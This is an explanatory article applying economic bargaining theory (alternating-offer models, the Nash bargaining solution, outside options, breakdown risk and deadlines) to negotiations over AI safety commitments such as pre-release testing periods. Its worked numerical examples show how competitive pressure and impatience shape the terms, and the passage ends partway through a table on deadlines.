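# Bargaining over AI safety commitments under competitive pressure

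## Who bargains over AI safety, and what do they bargain about?

AI developers, the companies that build and train advanced AI systems, make many safety commitments, which are promises to do or not do something in order to reduce harm. For example, a developer may agree to let outsiders test a model before its public release, or to forbid customers from using it for certain purposes. Developers make some commitments unprompted and others because the law requires them, but many come out of negotiations in which the developer also wants something, such as a contract, a permit or a matching promise from a competitor. Rivals usually keep improving their products during the talks, so time spent negotiating costs the developer money.

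Economists have a detailed theory of how two sides divide the gains from a deal when waiting leaves them worse off. Its usual examples are house sales and wage disputes, and no study has yet estimated it with data from AI safety deals. Its concepts apply to these deals fairly easily, but it is much less certain that its predictions do.

### Why a commitment needs a bargain

Following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, says a bargaining problem exists when there are several agreements that would hold once made and that every party prefers to no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. Fearon was writing about treaties between states. Diplomats can nearly always write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, so they have to settle on one version before they can worry about enforcement, meaning how the parties detect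 and deter breaches. The same goes for an agreement to test an AI model. The tests could last two weeks or ten, and the developer might show the government all of the results or a summary. The developer and the government may both prefer any of these versions to no agreement, but they will still favour different ones.

A developer could adopt the strictest version by itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why it may not. Safety work takes money, staff and time, and delay hurts most when being first to market is valuable. It can also mean refusing to build a lucrative product. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make their products safe despite these drawbacks, but Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker for AI, partly because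 buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is.

Governments sometimes bargain over safety rules and sometimes simply impose them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the second case. A regulator sets minimum safety levels with strict penalties. One company then builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it to a particular use. The two bargain over how to share the revenue, but they cannot negotiate the safety minimums. The result depends on which companies the minimums bind. In one numerical example, a minimum that applied only to the adapting companies made two of three finished products less safe than they would have been with no rule, because the builder cut its own safety work, knowing that the others would have to make up the difference. Minimums for both kinds of company avoided this, and well-chosen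 ones can leave every regulated company better off, because each can count on the others' effort. A company may therefore want a rule. Askell and colleagues mention that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, a technology it sold.

The United States has issued few orders of this kind, and some did not last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 presidential order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that ended when the administration changed. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.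 When a government relies on voluntary agreements, it has to offer terms that companies will accept.

### The parties

**Developer and government as regulator.** The government wants assurance that a model will not cause serious harm, but does not want to drive the industry away. The developer wants to release on schedule, under predictable conditions. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government before release so that a Commerce Department centre could assess their capabilities and security (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Such terms are not always public. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model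 evaluation framework*, 2026).

**Developer and government as customer.** A ministry or an army wants a capable model with as few restrictions on its use as possible. The developer wants the contract but may also want to rule out some uses. This reverses the usual roles, because the company asks for the safety term and the state resists it, as happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

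**Developer and charity regulator or investor.** A charity regulator, usually a state attorney general in the United States, wants a charity's assets to keep serving its public purpose. The developer, like OpenAI in 2025, wants approval for a corporate structure in which it can raise capital. Investors want a return, while the developer wants their money without losing control over safety decisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes companies that sincerely mean to put safety first but still face pressure from shareholders to cut corners.

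**Developer and rival developer.** Each developer wants its rival to be at least as careful, and as slow, as itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He added that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Two companies may therefore need a government's consent before they can begin to bargain.

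### The terms

The simplest thing to bargain over is how long outsiders may test a model before its release, because weeks are easy to count and split.

Auditors can also have different degrees of access, from seeing only a finished model to working inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, including access to how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such access also helps with enforcement, since a promise to slow development means little if nobody can check whether the company is keeping it.

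Limits on use restrict what customers may do with a model after they have it. The parties can negotiate over which purposes are forbidden, what exceptions apply, and who decides whether a particular use is allowed.

A power to halt a release is harder to compromise on than a number of weeks, because either someone can stop the release or nobody can. But the parties can still bargain over who holds the power, what evidence the holder needs to use it, and how soon the developer can appeal.

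Finally, a developer can delay training, either by starting its next model later or by waiting before it uses a new model to help build the one after. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters's comparison with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require. Anthropic took these steps on its own, not as part of a bargain, but the gap between 14 and 90 days gives an idea of how much room there can be to bargain over a single term. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, although one morning's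 price is weak evidence of what shareholders want.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose a government agency wants to test a new model before release. It cannot force the developer to agree, but it can offer a clearance that large customers trust. The developer would accept up to ten weeks of delay to get the clearance, and the agency finds testing worthwhile only if it lasts more than two weeks. Both sides therefore prefer any test between two and ten weeks long to no deal, but the developer wants the length to be close to two weeks and the agency wants it close to ten.

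The *surplus* is the total amount the parties gain by making a deal. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house that the owner values at £50,000 and a buyer at £70,000. The surplus is £20,000, and the price determines how they split it. In the testing case, the surplus is worth eight weeks of delay, provided that the agency gains as much from each extra week as the developer loses.

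That proviso often fails. A higher price for a house only moves money from the buyer to the seller, whereas an extra week of testing may do the public far more good than it costs the company, or far less. Safety terms can therefore change the size of the surplus as well as its division. The surplus also leaves out everyone who isn't part of the negotiation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it. Similarly, two developers could make a deal that benefits them both but leaves the public worse off.

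A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it receives in each period while talks continue without a deal. If a developer can keep selling its previous model during the negotiations, its disagreement payoff is the income from those sales. Muthoo calls this an inside option. For example, someone selling her house has an inside option because she can live in it while she negotiates.

An *outside option* is what a party gets if it leaves the talks for good. A defence ministry that could buy a similar model from another supplier has a valuable outside option. In the theory, the two ideas affect the outcome in different ways, though they are easy to confuse.

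A party's *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a payoff's value the party still places on it if it comes one round later. If a developer would value a deal next month at 90 percent of the same deal today, its monthly discount factor is 0.9. After three months of talks, the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent of its original value. The discount factor depends on the length of a round. If the two sides exchange offers four times a month, the same developer's discount factor is about 0.974 per round.

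*Urgency*, also called impatience, is how much a party loses from each further round without agreement. A low discount factor means high urgency. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) also considers a fixed loss per round. An AI developer has such a loss if it pays for idle computers every week until an investor signs. Without urgency, the parties would have little reason to end talks. The paper quotes the economist John Cross, who wrote that if the date of agreement did not matter to the parties, "it would not matter if they agreed at all".

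A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the time came. Economists need the idea because threats otherwise make almost any result possible. Suppose one party vows to accept no less than 90 percent of the surplus. If the other believes the vow, its best option is to take the remaining 10. But a vow to hold out for 60 percent, or for 30, would work just as well, so the theory could not predict the outcome. Binmore and colleagues therefore disregard threats that a party would not want to carry out. For example, a developer can ignore a government agency's threat to drop its model overnight if the agency depends on the model so heavily that leaving would hurt it more than the developer's terms do. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offer model, two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts. By excluding such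 threats and accounting for each party's urgency, the model predicts a single outcome, in which a party gets a smaller share the more urgently it wants a deal.

### Competitive pressure and shared interests

Much of a developer's urgency comes from its rivals. A company that releases a model a month late loses roughly a month's sales if it has no competitors, but it may lose some customers for years if a rival launches during that month. In bargaining terms, competitive pressure is a cost of delay that rivals create. Askell and colleagues list some of its sources: an early entrant can make it inconvenient for users to switch, and can secure scarce hardware and researchers before others do.

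This cost can affect a negotiation in two ways. If the developer cannot release its model without a deal, each week of negotiating is expensive, so the developer is in a hurry to sign. If it can release without a deal, negotiating costs it little, but each week of testing the deal requires becomes more expensive. Suppose a rival's arrival doubles the cost of each week's delay in the testing example. The developer would then accept at most five weeks of testing in exchange for the clearance, and the range of possible deals would shrink from between two and ten weeks to between two and five.

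Competitive pressure varies in strength. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that a leader far ahead of the field has less reason to trade safety for speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, and calls for evidence in each setting.

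Governments that bargain with developers can feel the same pressure. A state that demands long tests may fear that the delay will help a rival state. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so wants the United States to pause and seek an international deal.

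Developers can also have reasons other than profit to invest in safety, because people who work at these companies care what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers in much of their analysis, but only as a worst case. They do not believe companies are like this, and they warn that treating them that way can help to make it true. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that competitors took more interest in its safety practices once job candidates cited them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is not a neutral source, and in the same essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

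Still, a developer that cares about safety bargains differently. If the developer in the original testing example values each week of testing at a quarter of what the week costs it, the clearance makes up for as many as thirteen weeks instead of ten. More deals are then possible, though the developer would still prefer three weeks to thirteen. If it valued the first few weeks at more than their cost, it would run those tests without asking for anything in return, and the two sides would bargain only over the remaining weeks.

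## Why does the more urgent side concede more in the alternating-offer model?

Two parties that know which deals they would both accept still have to choose one. According to Binmore and colleagues, economists long agreed that the choice depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, left it to the psychology of the bargainers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that the parties' attitudes to delay can be enough to determine which deal they reach. Two equally skilled negotiators who know everything about each other will still divide the surplus unequally if one of them loses more by waiting.

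### The model and its assumptions

In Rubinstein's alternating-offer model, party 1 makes the first proposal. After each refusal one round passes before the other side proposes, and neither has to stand by an offer it made earlier. The result rests on six assumptions:

1. There are exactly two parties, and they need nobody else's consent.
2. The surplus has a fixed size, and the parties can divide it in any proportion.
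3. Each party knows the other's preferences, including how much the other loses from delay. Both care only about the terms and the date of the deal, so neither minds accepting an offer that is worse than one it refused earlier.
4. Delay is costly to both. In the most common version each party has a constant discount factor, d1 for party 1 and d2 for party 2, and both get nothing if the talks never end.
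5. There is no deadline. After any refusal, both parties expect another chance to agree.
6. The deal is binding, so both parties carry out whatever they sign.

A negotiation between one developer and one government over the length of a test fits this description fairly well, but other safety negotiations fit it less well. Two rival developers that promise each other to slow down may have no court to enforce the promise, and a government seldom knows exactly what a week's delay costs a company. The basic model also leaves out the option of leaving to negotiate with another partner.

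Patience helps a party only if it can make proposals of its own. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) compares several procedures for dividing the same surplus. If party 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, in theory it gets everything, because party 2 gains nothing by refusing. Party 1 also gets everything if it can repeat its offers forever while party 2 can only accept or reject them, even when party 2 loses almost nothing by waiting. If the model is right, patience doesn't help a developer when a government announces its terms and refuses to hear alternatives.

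### Dividing 30 days of testing

Suppose a developer and a government have agreed on everything except how long, from 0 to 30 days, the government may test a new model before its release. With 30 days of testing, the developer would be no better off than with no deal, and with 0 days, the same would be true of the government. The government values each day of testing equally, and the developer values each day avoided equally, so they are in effect dividing 30 days. They take turns making offers, one a week. The developer's discount factor is 0.90 per week, perhaps because customers are signing with a rival in the meantime, and the government's is 0.98. These numbers are invented to show how the model works.

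Whoever proposes wants to offer the least that the other side will accept. The other side will accept anything at least as good as what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal a week later, discounted for the delay. Let x be the fraction of the surplus that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the fraction that party 2 keeps when it proposes. Then x and y must satisfy two conditions.

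- Party 2 is indifferent between accepting what party 1 offers now and getting y one round later: 1 − x = d2·y.
- Party 1 is indifferent between accepting what party 2 offers now and getting x one round later: 1 − y = d1·x.

The second equation gives y = 1 − d1·x. Putting this into the first gives 1 − x = d2 − d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

By the same steps, party 2 keeps y = (1 − d1)/(1 − d1·d2) when it is the one proposing.

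If the developer proposes first, it keeps 0.02/0.118 of the surplus, or 17 percent. That is 5.1 of the 30 days, so it accepts 24.9 days of testing. If the government proposes first, it gets 25.4 days and the developer keeps 4.6. Neither side gains by refusing the other's proposal. A government that refused 24.9 days could get 25.4 a week later, but at a discount factor of 0.98 that is worth 24.9 days now. A developer that refused 4.6 days could keep 5.1 a week later, but at a discount factor of 0.90 that is worth 4.6 days now.

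The outcome for other discount factors follows from the same formulas:

| Weekly discount factors | Testing if the developer proposes first | Testing if the government proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 0.90, government 0.98 | 24.9 days | 25.4 days |
| Both 0.90 | 14.2 days | 15.8 days |
| Both 0.98 | 14.8 days | 15.2 days |
| Developer 0.98, government 0.90 | 4.6 days | 5.1 days |

Swapping the two discount factors changes only which side loses more by waiting, but it cuts the test from about 25 days to about 5. The model being tested is just as dangerous in both cases, and the tests are just as good at finding problems.

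The shares adjust until both sides would lose equally from another week's delay. At the solution, the developer would lose 10 percent of about 5 days and the government 2 percent of about 25 days, which is half a day each. If the developer expected a larger share, it would lose more from a week's delay than the government would, and it would be willing to give up some of that share to avoid the wait.

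In this model, relative urgency matters far more than total urgency. Suppose the whole field speeds up, so that a one-week delay harms each side as much as a two-week delay did before. The discount factors fall to 0.81 for the developer and 0.9604 for the government. The developer still accepts 24.7 days if it proposes first and 25.7 if the government does. Competitive pressure therefore weakens the developer only if it hurries the developer more than it hurries the government.

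Small changes in the patient side's cost of delay have large effects. If the government loses 4 percent a week instead of 2, the developer, proposing first, has to accept a test of only 21.2 days. Raising the developer's weekly loss from 10 percent to 12 would lengthen the test by less than a day, because that increases its cost of delay by only a fifth, while going from 2 percent to 4 doubles the government's.

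Diminishing returns to testing would weaken the government in a similar way. Testers may find the worst problems in the first week and few new ones in the fourth. If, for example, four times as many days are worth only twice as much to the government, it would give up about 4 percent of the days to avoid losing 2 percent of the value of a deal. The result is again about 21.2 days of testing. The discount factor is still 0.98, but the government has less reason to hold out for the last few days.

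### Why only one division survives

The two indifference conditions identify one equilibrium, but there could be others. Almost any division is possible if the parties believe threats that nobody would want to carry out, like the vows to hold out for 90 or 60 percent. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows how subgame perfection rules these divisions out.

Suppose both sides plan always to propose 15 days of testing and to refuse anything worse, but the government proposes 16, which leaves the developer 14. The developer's plan is to refuse and get its 15 days a week later. But because of the delay, those 15 days are worth only 13.5 to it now, so it does better to accept 14. The government can see this in advance, so it has no reason to believe the developer's threat to refuse.

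Showing that every alternative fails takes more work. In reading notes on the 1982 paper, Rasmusen (2001) attributes the difficulty of the original proof to its generality, since it covers many kinds of delay cost at once. Economists now usually teach a shorter proof from *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984), a paper about a firm that can, with some difficulty, switch between rival workers. The proof compares the best and worst outcomes a party could get in any equilibrium and shows that they are equal.

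In the testing example, the developer cannot keep more than 30 days when it proposes. If it refuses a government proposal, the best it can hope for is therefore 30 days a week later, which are worth 27 now. It will accept anything better than that, so the government can count on about 3 days whenever it proposes. When the developer proposes, the government will therefore refuse anything less than 2.94 days, which is 3 days discounted by one week. This means the developer cannot keep more than 27.06 days. Repeating the argument with 27.06 in place of 30 lowers the limit to 24.47, and further repetitions bring it down towards 5.1.

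The worst case works the same way. Suppose the developer might end up with nothing. The most the government could then hope for after refusing an offer is 30 days a week later, worth 29.4 now. It will accept anything better, so a developer that proposes can be sure of about 0.6 days. Repeating the argument raises this floor to 1.13 days and eventually to 5.1, where it meets the ceiling. Shaked and Sutton reach the same result in a few lines of algebra, without repeating the argument. They do not assume that the parties behave the same way every round, so even strategies that depend on the whole history of the talks cannot produce a different result.

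The proof requires a surplus that the parties can divide finely. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, two equally patient people can split a dollar only into whole cents, and any division can be an equilibrium if their discount factor is above 0.99. This could matter for testing periods, which usually run for whole days. A developer that expects to keep 8 days will turn down 7, because 8 days next week are worth 7.2 now, and the government cannot offer 7.5. In the example with weekly offers, every whole number of testing days from 20 to 30 is therefore an equilibrium, and daily offers widen the range to 0 to 30. Binmore and colleagues think the problem is usually minor, because people tend to distinguish amounts more finely than they distinguish losses from delay. Negotiators can also make the units smaller, for instance by bargaining over hours or the number of testers.

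The rule that the more urgent side concedes more is a result about two-sided talks, and it does not automatically carry over to a pact among several developers. Binmore and colleagues describe an example in which three parties take turns to propose and all must consent. Any division is possible once the parties value next round's payoff at half or more of today's. If a proposer asks for too much, the other two can switch to expecting a division that gives everything to one of them, and this threat is worth carrying out. If a majority can decide, patience can even be a disadvantage, because a patient party demands more for its vote and the others may prefer a partner who asks for less. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) cites a 2005 theorem by Kawamori to this effect, which holds when the parties are nearly equal in patience and in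 their chances of making a proposal.

### Why nobody actually waits

In the model, party 2 accepts the first offer. Both parties can work out in advance how the talks would go, so they would learn nothing by waiting, and each week of delay would shrink what they have to share.

In the example, if the developer waits a week and then signs the government's proposal of 25.4 days, the deal is worth 24.9 days to the government in today's terms and 4.1 to the developer. That totals 29 days, so the delay has wasted one. If the developer instead offers 24.9 days immediately, the government is exactly as well off and the developer keeps 5.1, gaining the whole day that waiting would have wasted.

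The proposer can always capture this saving, so it is better to propose first. If both parties have discount factor d, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + d) of the surplus and the other party gets d/(1 + d). This advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter, because a refusal then destroys less of the surplus. In the main example, it is worth half a day of testing when the parties exchange offers weekly, but less than two hours when they exchange them daily.

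As the rounds become very short, the advantage disappears and the formula becomes simpler. Let r1 and r2 be the parties' discount rates, meaning the rates at which the deal loses value to each of them as time passes. A discount factor for a round of length t is then e^(−r·t), where e is about 2.718. Party 1's share tends to

r2/(r1 + r2).

The developer's factor of 0.90 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.105 per week, and the government's 0.98 to about 0.020. As rounds get shorter, the developer's share tends to 16 percent, which leaves 25.2 days of testing, whoever makes the first offer. In this limit each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so a party that loses value five times as fast gets a fifth as much. Binmore and colleagues add that short rounds make the model more realistic. With long rounds, it is hard to explain why a party that has just refused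 an offer would wait a week before replying.

In the model, the parties sign at once, so the length of the talks doesn't show how urgently either side needed a deal. Time pressure works entirely through what both sides know would happen if one of them refused. A developer that accepts 25 days of testing on the first morning may have done so because it could not withstand a second week of talks, though an observer who saw only a quick and friendly agreement might conclude that time pressure had played no part.

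For the same reason, a party can get better terms by preparing for a delay, even if the delay never comes. Muthoo gives the example of a union that builds up a strike fund before wage talks, or a firm that builds up its stock of finished goods. Before its confrontation with the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government had the British coal board accumulate a year's supply of coal. Muthoo notes that such reserves cost money, which a party has to weigh against the better deal it expects. A developer could do something similar by opening talks about testing months before its planned release, when a week's delay would hurt it much less than it would once the model is finished and customers are expecting it.

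Real talks often drag on, so real bargainers must differ from those in the model. Most explanations concern what the parties know or what they have promised to others. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2017), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, asks whether attitudes to time alone could cause delay. A constant discount factor implies that a party minds a week's wait equally whether it starts today or in a month, which is not true of many people. Some have a present bias, meaning that they mind a delay most when they could otherwise have the reward at once. The paper proves that if both parties have this bias, then under standard assumptions there is still a single equilibrium, with immediate agreement. This result covers the forms of impatience that economists most often use to describe people who put things off. The terms of the agreement depend only on the parties' attitudes to a single round of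 delay.

Delay becomes possible if a party has the opposite tendency, which Schweighofer-Kodritsch calls a near-future bias. For example, a company might always regard a delay of one week as harmless but an extension from one week to two as serious. Today it would concede a lot to avoid the second week. But when that week arrives, it has become the harmless first week, so the company is more patient than it expected to be and will concede less. This can sustain equilibria in which the parties reject several gradually improving offers before they agree.

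### When each round costs a fixed amount

With a discount factor, a party's loss from delay is proportional to what it expects to get, whereas a fixed loss per round, such as the bill for idle computers, is the same whether a developer expects to win 5 days or 25. Rubinstein also solved the version in which party 1 loses a fixed amount c1 each round and party 2 loses c2. Party 1, which proposes first, gets the whole surplus if c1 is smaller than c2, but only c2 if c1 is larger.

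In the testing example, suppose each week without a deal is equivalent to a loss of 1 day of testing for the government and 1.1 days for the developer. If the developer proposes first, it avoids only 1 of the 30 days of testing and accepts the other 29. If the government proposes first, it gets all 30. But if the developer's weekly loss is 0.9 days instead of 1.1 and it proposes first, it can offer no testing and the government will accept, so a difference of 0.2 days in the weekly loss reduces testing by 29 days.

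This happens because the advantage accumulates. In the case where the developer's weekly cost is 1.1 days, if both sides expect the government to get 20 days whenever it proposes, the developer could offer 19 one round earlier, because the government would give up a day to avoid waiting a week. One round before that, the government could ask for 20.1, because the developer would concede 1.1 days to avoid its own week of waiting. The expectation of 20 days was therefore wrong, and the same reasoning raises any lower figure until it reaches the maximum of 30. With discount factors, the process stops earlier, because a side loses less from waiting as its share shrinks, whereas a fixed cost stays the same.

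When the two costs are equal, many divisions are possible in equilibrium. If the cost is no more than a third of the surplus, some of these equilibria involve delay, and Binmore and colleagues point out that the delay need not become negligible even when the rounds are very short.

A real developer probably faces both kinds of cost. Lost customers reduce the value of the clearance it is negotiating for, which resembles discounting, while salaries and idle machines are closer to a fixed charge. An outsider who knew only that the developer was in more of a hurry could therefore predict a test of about 25 days or one of 29 or 30, depending on which cost dominated. Extra pressure also has different effects in the two versions. With discount factors, each increase in the developer's urgency makes it concede a little more. With fixed costs, doubling the developer's weekly loss from 1.1 days to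 2.2 changes nothing, since it was already getting almost nothing, but a small change near the point where the two sides' costs are equal can change which side gets nearly everything.

An exact share such as 17 percent is thus only as reliable as the assumptions about the form and size of the costs and the order of the offers, and outsiders rarely know any of these for AI safety deals. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because in both versions of the model a party that becomes more urgent never gets a better deal and often gets a worse one.

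## Do deadlines, alternatives and the risk of collapse work like impatience?

A negotiator may be in a hurry because each week of talks costs it money, the talks could collapse, a deadline is close, or it has nobody else to deal with. Only the weekly cost is impatience in the sense of the alternating-offer model, where the party that loses a larger fraction of the deal's value each round gets the smaller share. The other pressures work differently, and some can help the party that is in more of a hurry.

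### The Nash bargaining solution

A formula that John Nash published in 1950 makes these pressures easier to compare. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Suppose again that a developer and a government are dividing 30 days of testing and both get nothing without a deal. An even split gives a product of 15 × 15 = 225, while a split of 10 and 20 gives 200, and a split of 5 and 25 gives 125.

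Nash listed conditions that a solution should meet, rather than modelling offers and refusals, and proved that only his solution meets them all. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) explains these conditions. No other deal may be better for both parties. Swapping the parties' names, changing the units in which they measure their gains, or removing a deal that they would not have chosen anyway must not change the outcome.

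A weighted version raises each gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. With gains g1 and g2 and weights a1 and a2, the solution is the deal that maximizes g1^a1 × g2^a2. When the parties divide a fixed surplus and value every unit of it equally, party 1 gets a1/(a1 + a2) of it, so a party with three times the other's weight gets three times as much.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this formula to alternating offers. They studied one model in which the parties dislike waiting and another in which they fear that the talks will break down. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, but the formula's inputs differ. In the waiting model, the gains reflect each party's attitude to delay, and the no-deal payoffs are what the parties would get if they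 talked forever without agreeing. In the breakdown model, the gains reflect attitudes to risk, and the no-deal payoffs are what each party would have after a collapse.

In the waiting model, each party's weight is 1 divided by its discount rate, which is r1 for the developer and r2 for the government. This follows from the two indifference conditions. With rounds of length t, the government's proposal leaves the developer e^(−r1·t) times what the developer would keep under its own proposal, and the developer's proposal leaves the government e^(−r2·t) times what the government would keep under its own. Raising the developer's amounts to the power 1/r1 and the government's to the power 1/r2 turns both factors into e^(−t), so the weighted product is the same for both proposals. The product has a single peak, which must lie between them. As the rounds get shorter, the two proposals converge on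 that peak.

In the testing example, the weights are about 9.5 for the developer and 49.5 for the government, which gives the same 25.2 days of testing as very short rounds did.

### When the talks may collapse

Suppose that neither side minds waiting, but each refusal carries a 5 percent chance that the talks end for good and leave both with nothing. Each side then values a deal one round later at 95 percent of the same deal today, as if both had a discount factor of 0.95. A developer that proposes first agrees to 14.6 days of testing. If the chance of collapse is only 1 percent, it agrees to 14.9 days. The size of the risk hardly changes the result because both sides face it equally.

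Most negotiators dislike waiting and also face some risk of breakdown. Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey shows how to combine the two. If talks collapse at a rate of λ per week, a party's weight becomes 1/(λ + r). In the main testing example, if the rate is 10 percent a week and both sides get nothing after a collapse, the test shortens from 25.2 days to 18.9. The risk of collapse helps the developer, the more impatient side, because it removes most of the government's relative advantage in patience. The developer's weekly rate of loss roughly doubles, from 0.105 to 0.205, while the government's rises sixfold, from 0.020 to 0.120.

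The price also depends on what each side would have left after a collapse. Muthoo returns to the house that the owner values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000, and adds a small daily chance that the housing market picks up and makes their deal pointless. The owner would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, while the buyer would find another house and gain £7,000. That leaves £10,000 of the original £20,000 surplus to bargain over. If they split it equally, the price is £58,000 instead of £60,000, because the buyer would gain more than the owner if the deal collapsed.

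Muthoo adds that the party more averse to risk gets less. Suppose the government would rather have 7.5 days of testing for certain than toss a coin for 30 days or none, and the developer is indifferent between a gamble and its average result. If neither minds waiting, the Nash bargaining solution is 10 days of testing instead of 15. A government that very much wants to avoid an untested release might be in this position, because it would accept a short test rather than risk getting none.

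In these models the parties cannot affect the chance of a collapse, but in Rasmusen's model it depends on how tough they are. In his simplest example, each party picks a level of toughness, and they divide the surplus in proportion to these levels. The chance of breakdown is the sum of the levels divided by 12. In equilibrium both choose 3, so they would share the surplus equally, but the talks fail half the time and leave nothing to share. Both would be better off if both were gentler, but neither gains by being gentler alone. The failure rate depends on the formula assumed, and it falls to about 17 percent in a variant where the danger is slight at first and then climbs steeply as toughness increases. The split is equal in both cases because a party with a larger share would lose more in a collapse and so has less reason to be tough.

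### Alternatives

In the alternating-offer model, an outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by staying in the talks. Negotiators often assume instead that any alternative strengthens their position.

Suppose the developer could get a different clearance, say from a foreign government, and that this is worth 10 percent of the surplus to it, or as much as avoiding 3 days of testing. In the version with weekly offers, the government already lets the developer avoid 4.6 days of testing whenever the government proposes. The government knows the developer would not give that up for the other clearance, so the test still lasts 24.9 days if the developer proposes first.

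An alternative worth 40 percent of the surplus, or 12 days, does change the outcome, because the developer will walk out unless the government leaves it 12 days. When the government proposes, it therefore gets 18 days of testing. When the developer proposes a week earlier, the government will accept 0.98 × 18, so the test lasts 17.6 days.

The alternative also protects the developer from its own impatience. If the developer's weekly discount factor fell from 0.90 to 0.80, it would still have to accept only 17.6 days of testing, compared with 27.2 if it had no alternative. The government has less use for an alternative. It can already count on 24.9 days by staying in the negotiation, so an alternative would matter only if it were worth more than that.

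Economists often used to treat outside options as the no-deal payoffs in the Nash formula, so that each party got the value of its alternative plus a share of whatever remained. By that method, even the 3-day alternative would have helped the developer, cutting the test from 25.2 days to 22.7. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this method in the laboratory with the prediction that an alternative is irrelevant unless a bargainer would really take it. That prediction did well against the conventional one.

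The older method is right if a party would end up with its alternative by chance rather than by choice. Suppose the two sides are equally patient and the developer's fallback is worth 12 days. If the developer decides for itself whether to leave, the fallback changes nothing, because the developer can get about 15 days by staying. But if neither side minds waiting and the only pressure is the risk that the talks collapse by accident, the developer gets its 12 days plus half of the other 18, and the test lasts 9 days instead of 15.

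The outside-option result depends on the rule that a party can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve the terms. Binmore and colleagues describe work by Avner Shaked on negotiators who can leave just after the *other* side refuses an offer, as traders might do by hanging up the telephone. Such a negotiator can claim that an offer is final. The other side believes it in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer predicts a single outcome.

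A party can also have an outside option without having another partner to turn to. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) applies the idea to a party that can impose a settlement by legal, military or political means, at some loss to itself.

### Deadlines

If the talks have a last possible round, the parties can work backwards from it. Ingolf Ståhl, who studied alternating offers before Rubinstein did, took this approach. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) sets out the steps for two parties who get nothing if the deadline passes. With one round left, the proposer's offer is effectively take-it-or-leave-it, so the proposer can claim the entire surplus. With two rounds left, the other side could refuse the first offer and claim the entire surplus in the last round, so the first proposer has to offer it the value of that surplus, discounted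 for the delay. *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), a set of lecture slides, solves this two-round case for parties with different discount factors. The first proposer keeps 1 − d2, which is only 2 percent in the testing example.

Repeating the steps gives the result for any number of weekly rounds, with the developer always proposing first:

| Rounds until the deadline | Who makes the last offer | Length of test |
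|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | 0 days |
| 2 | Government | 29.4 days |
| 3 | Developer | 2.9 days |
| 4 | Government | 28.9 days |
| 10 | Government | 27.6 days |
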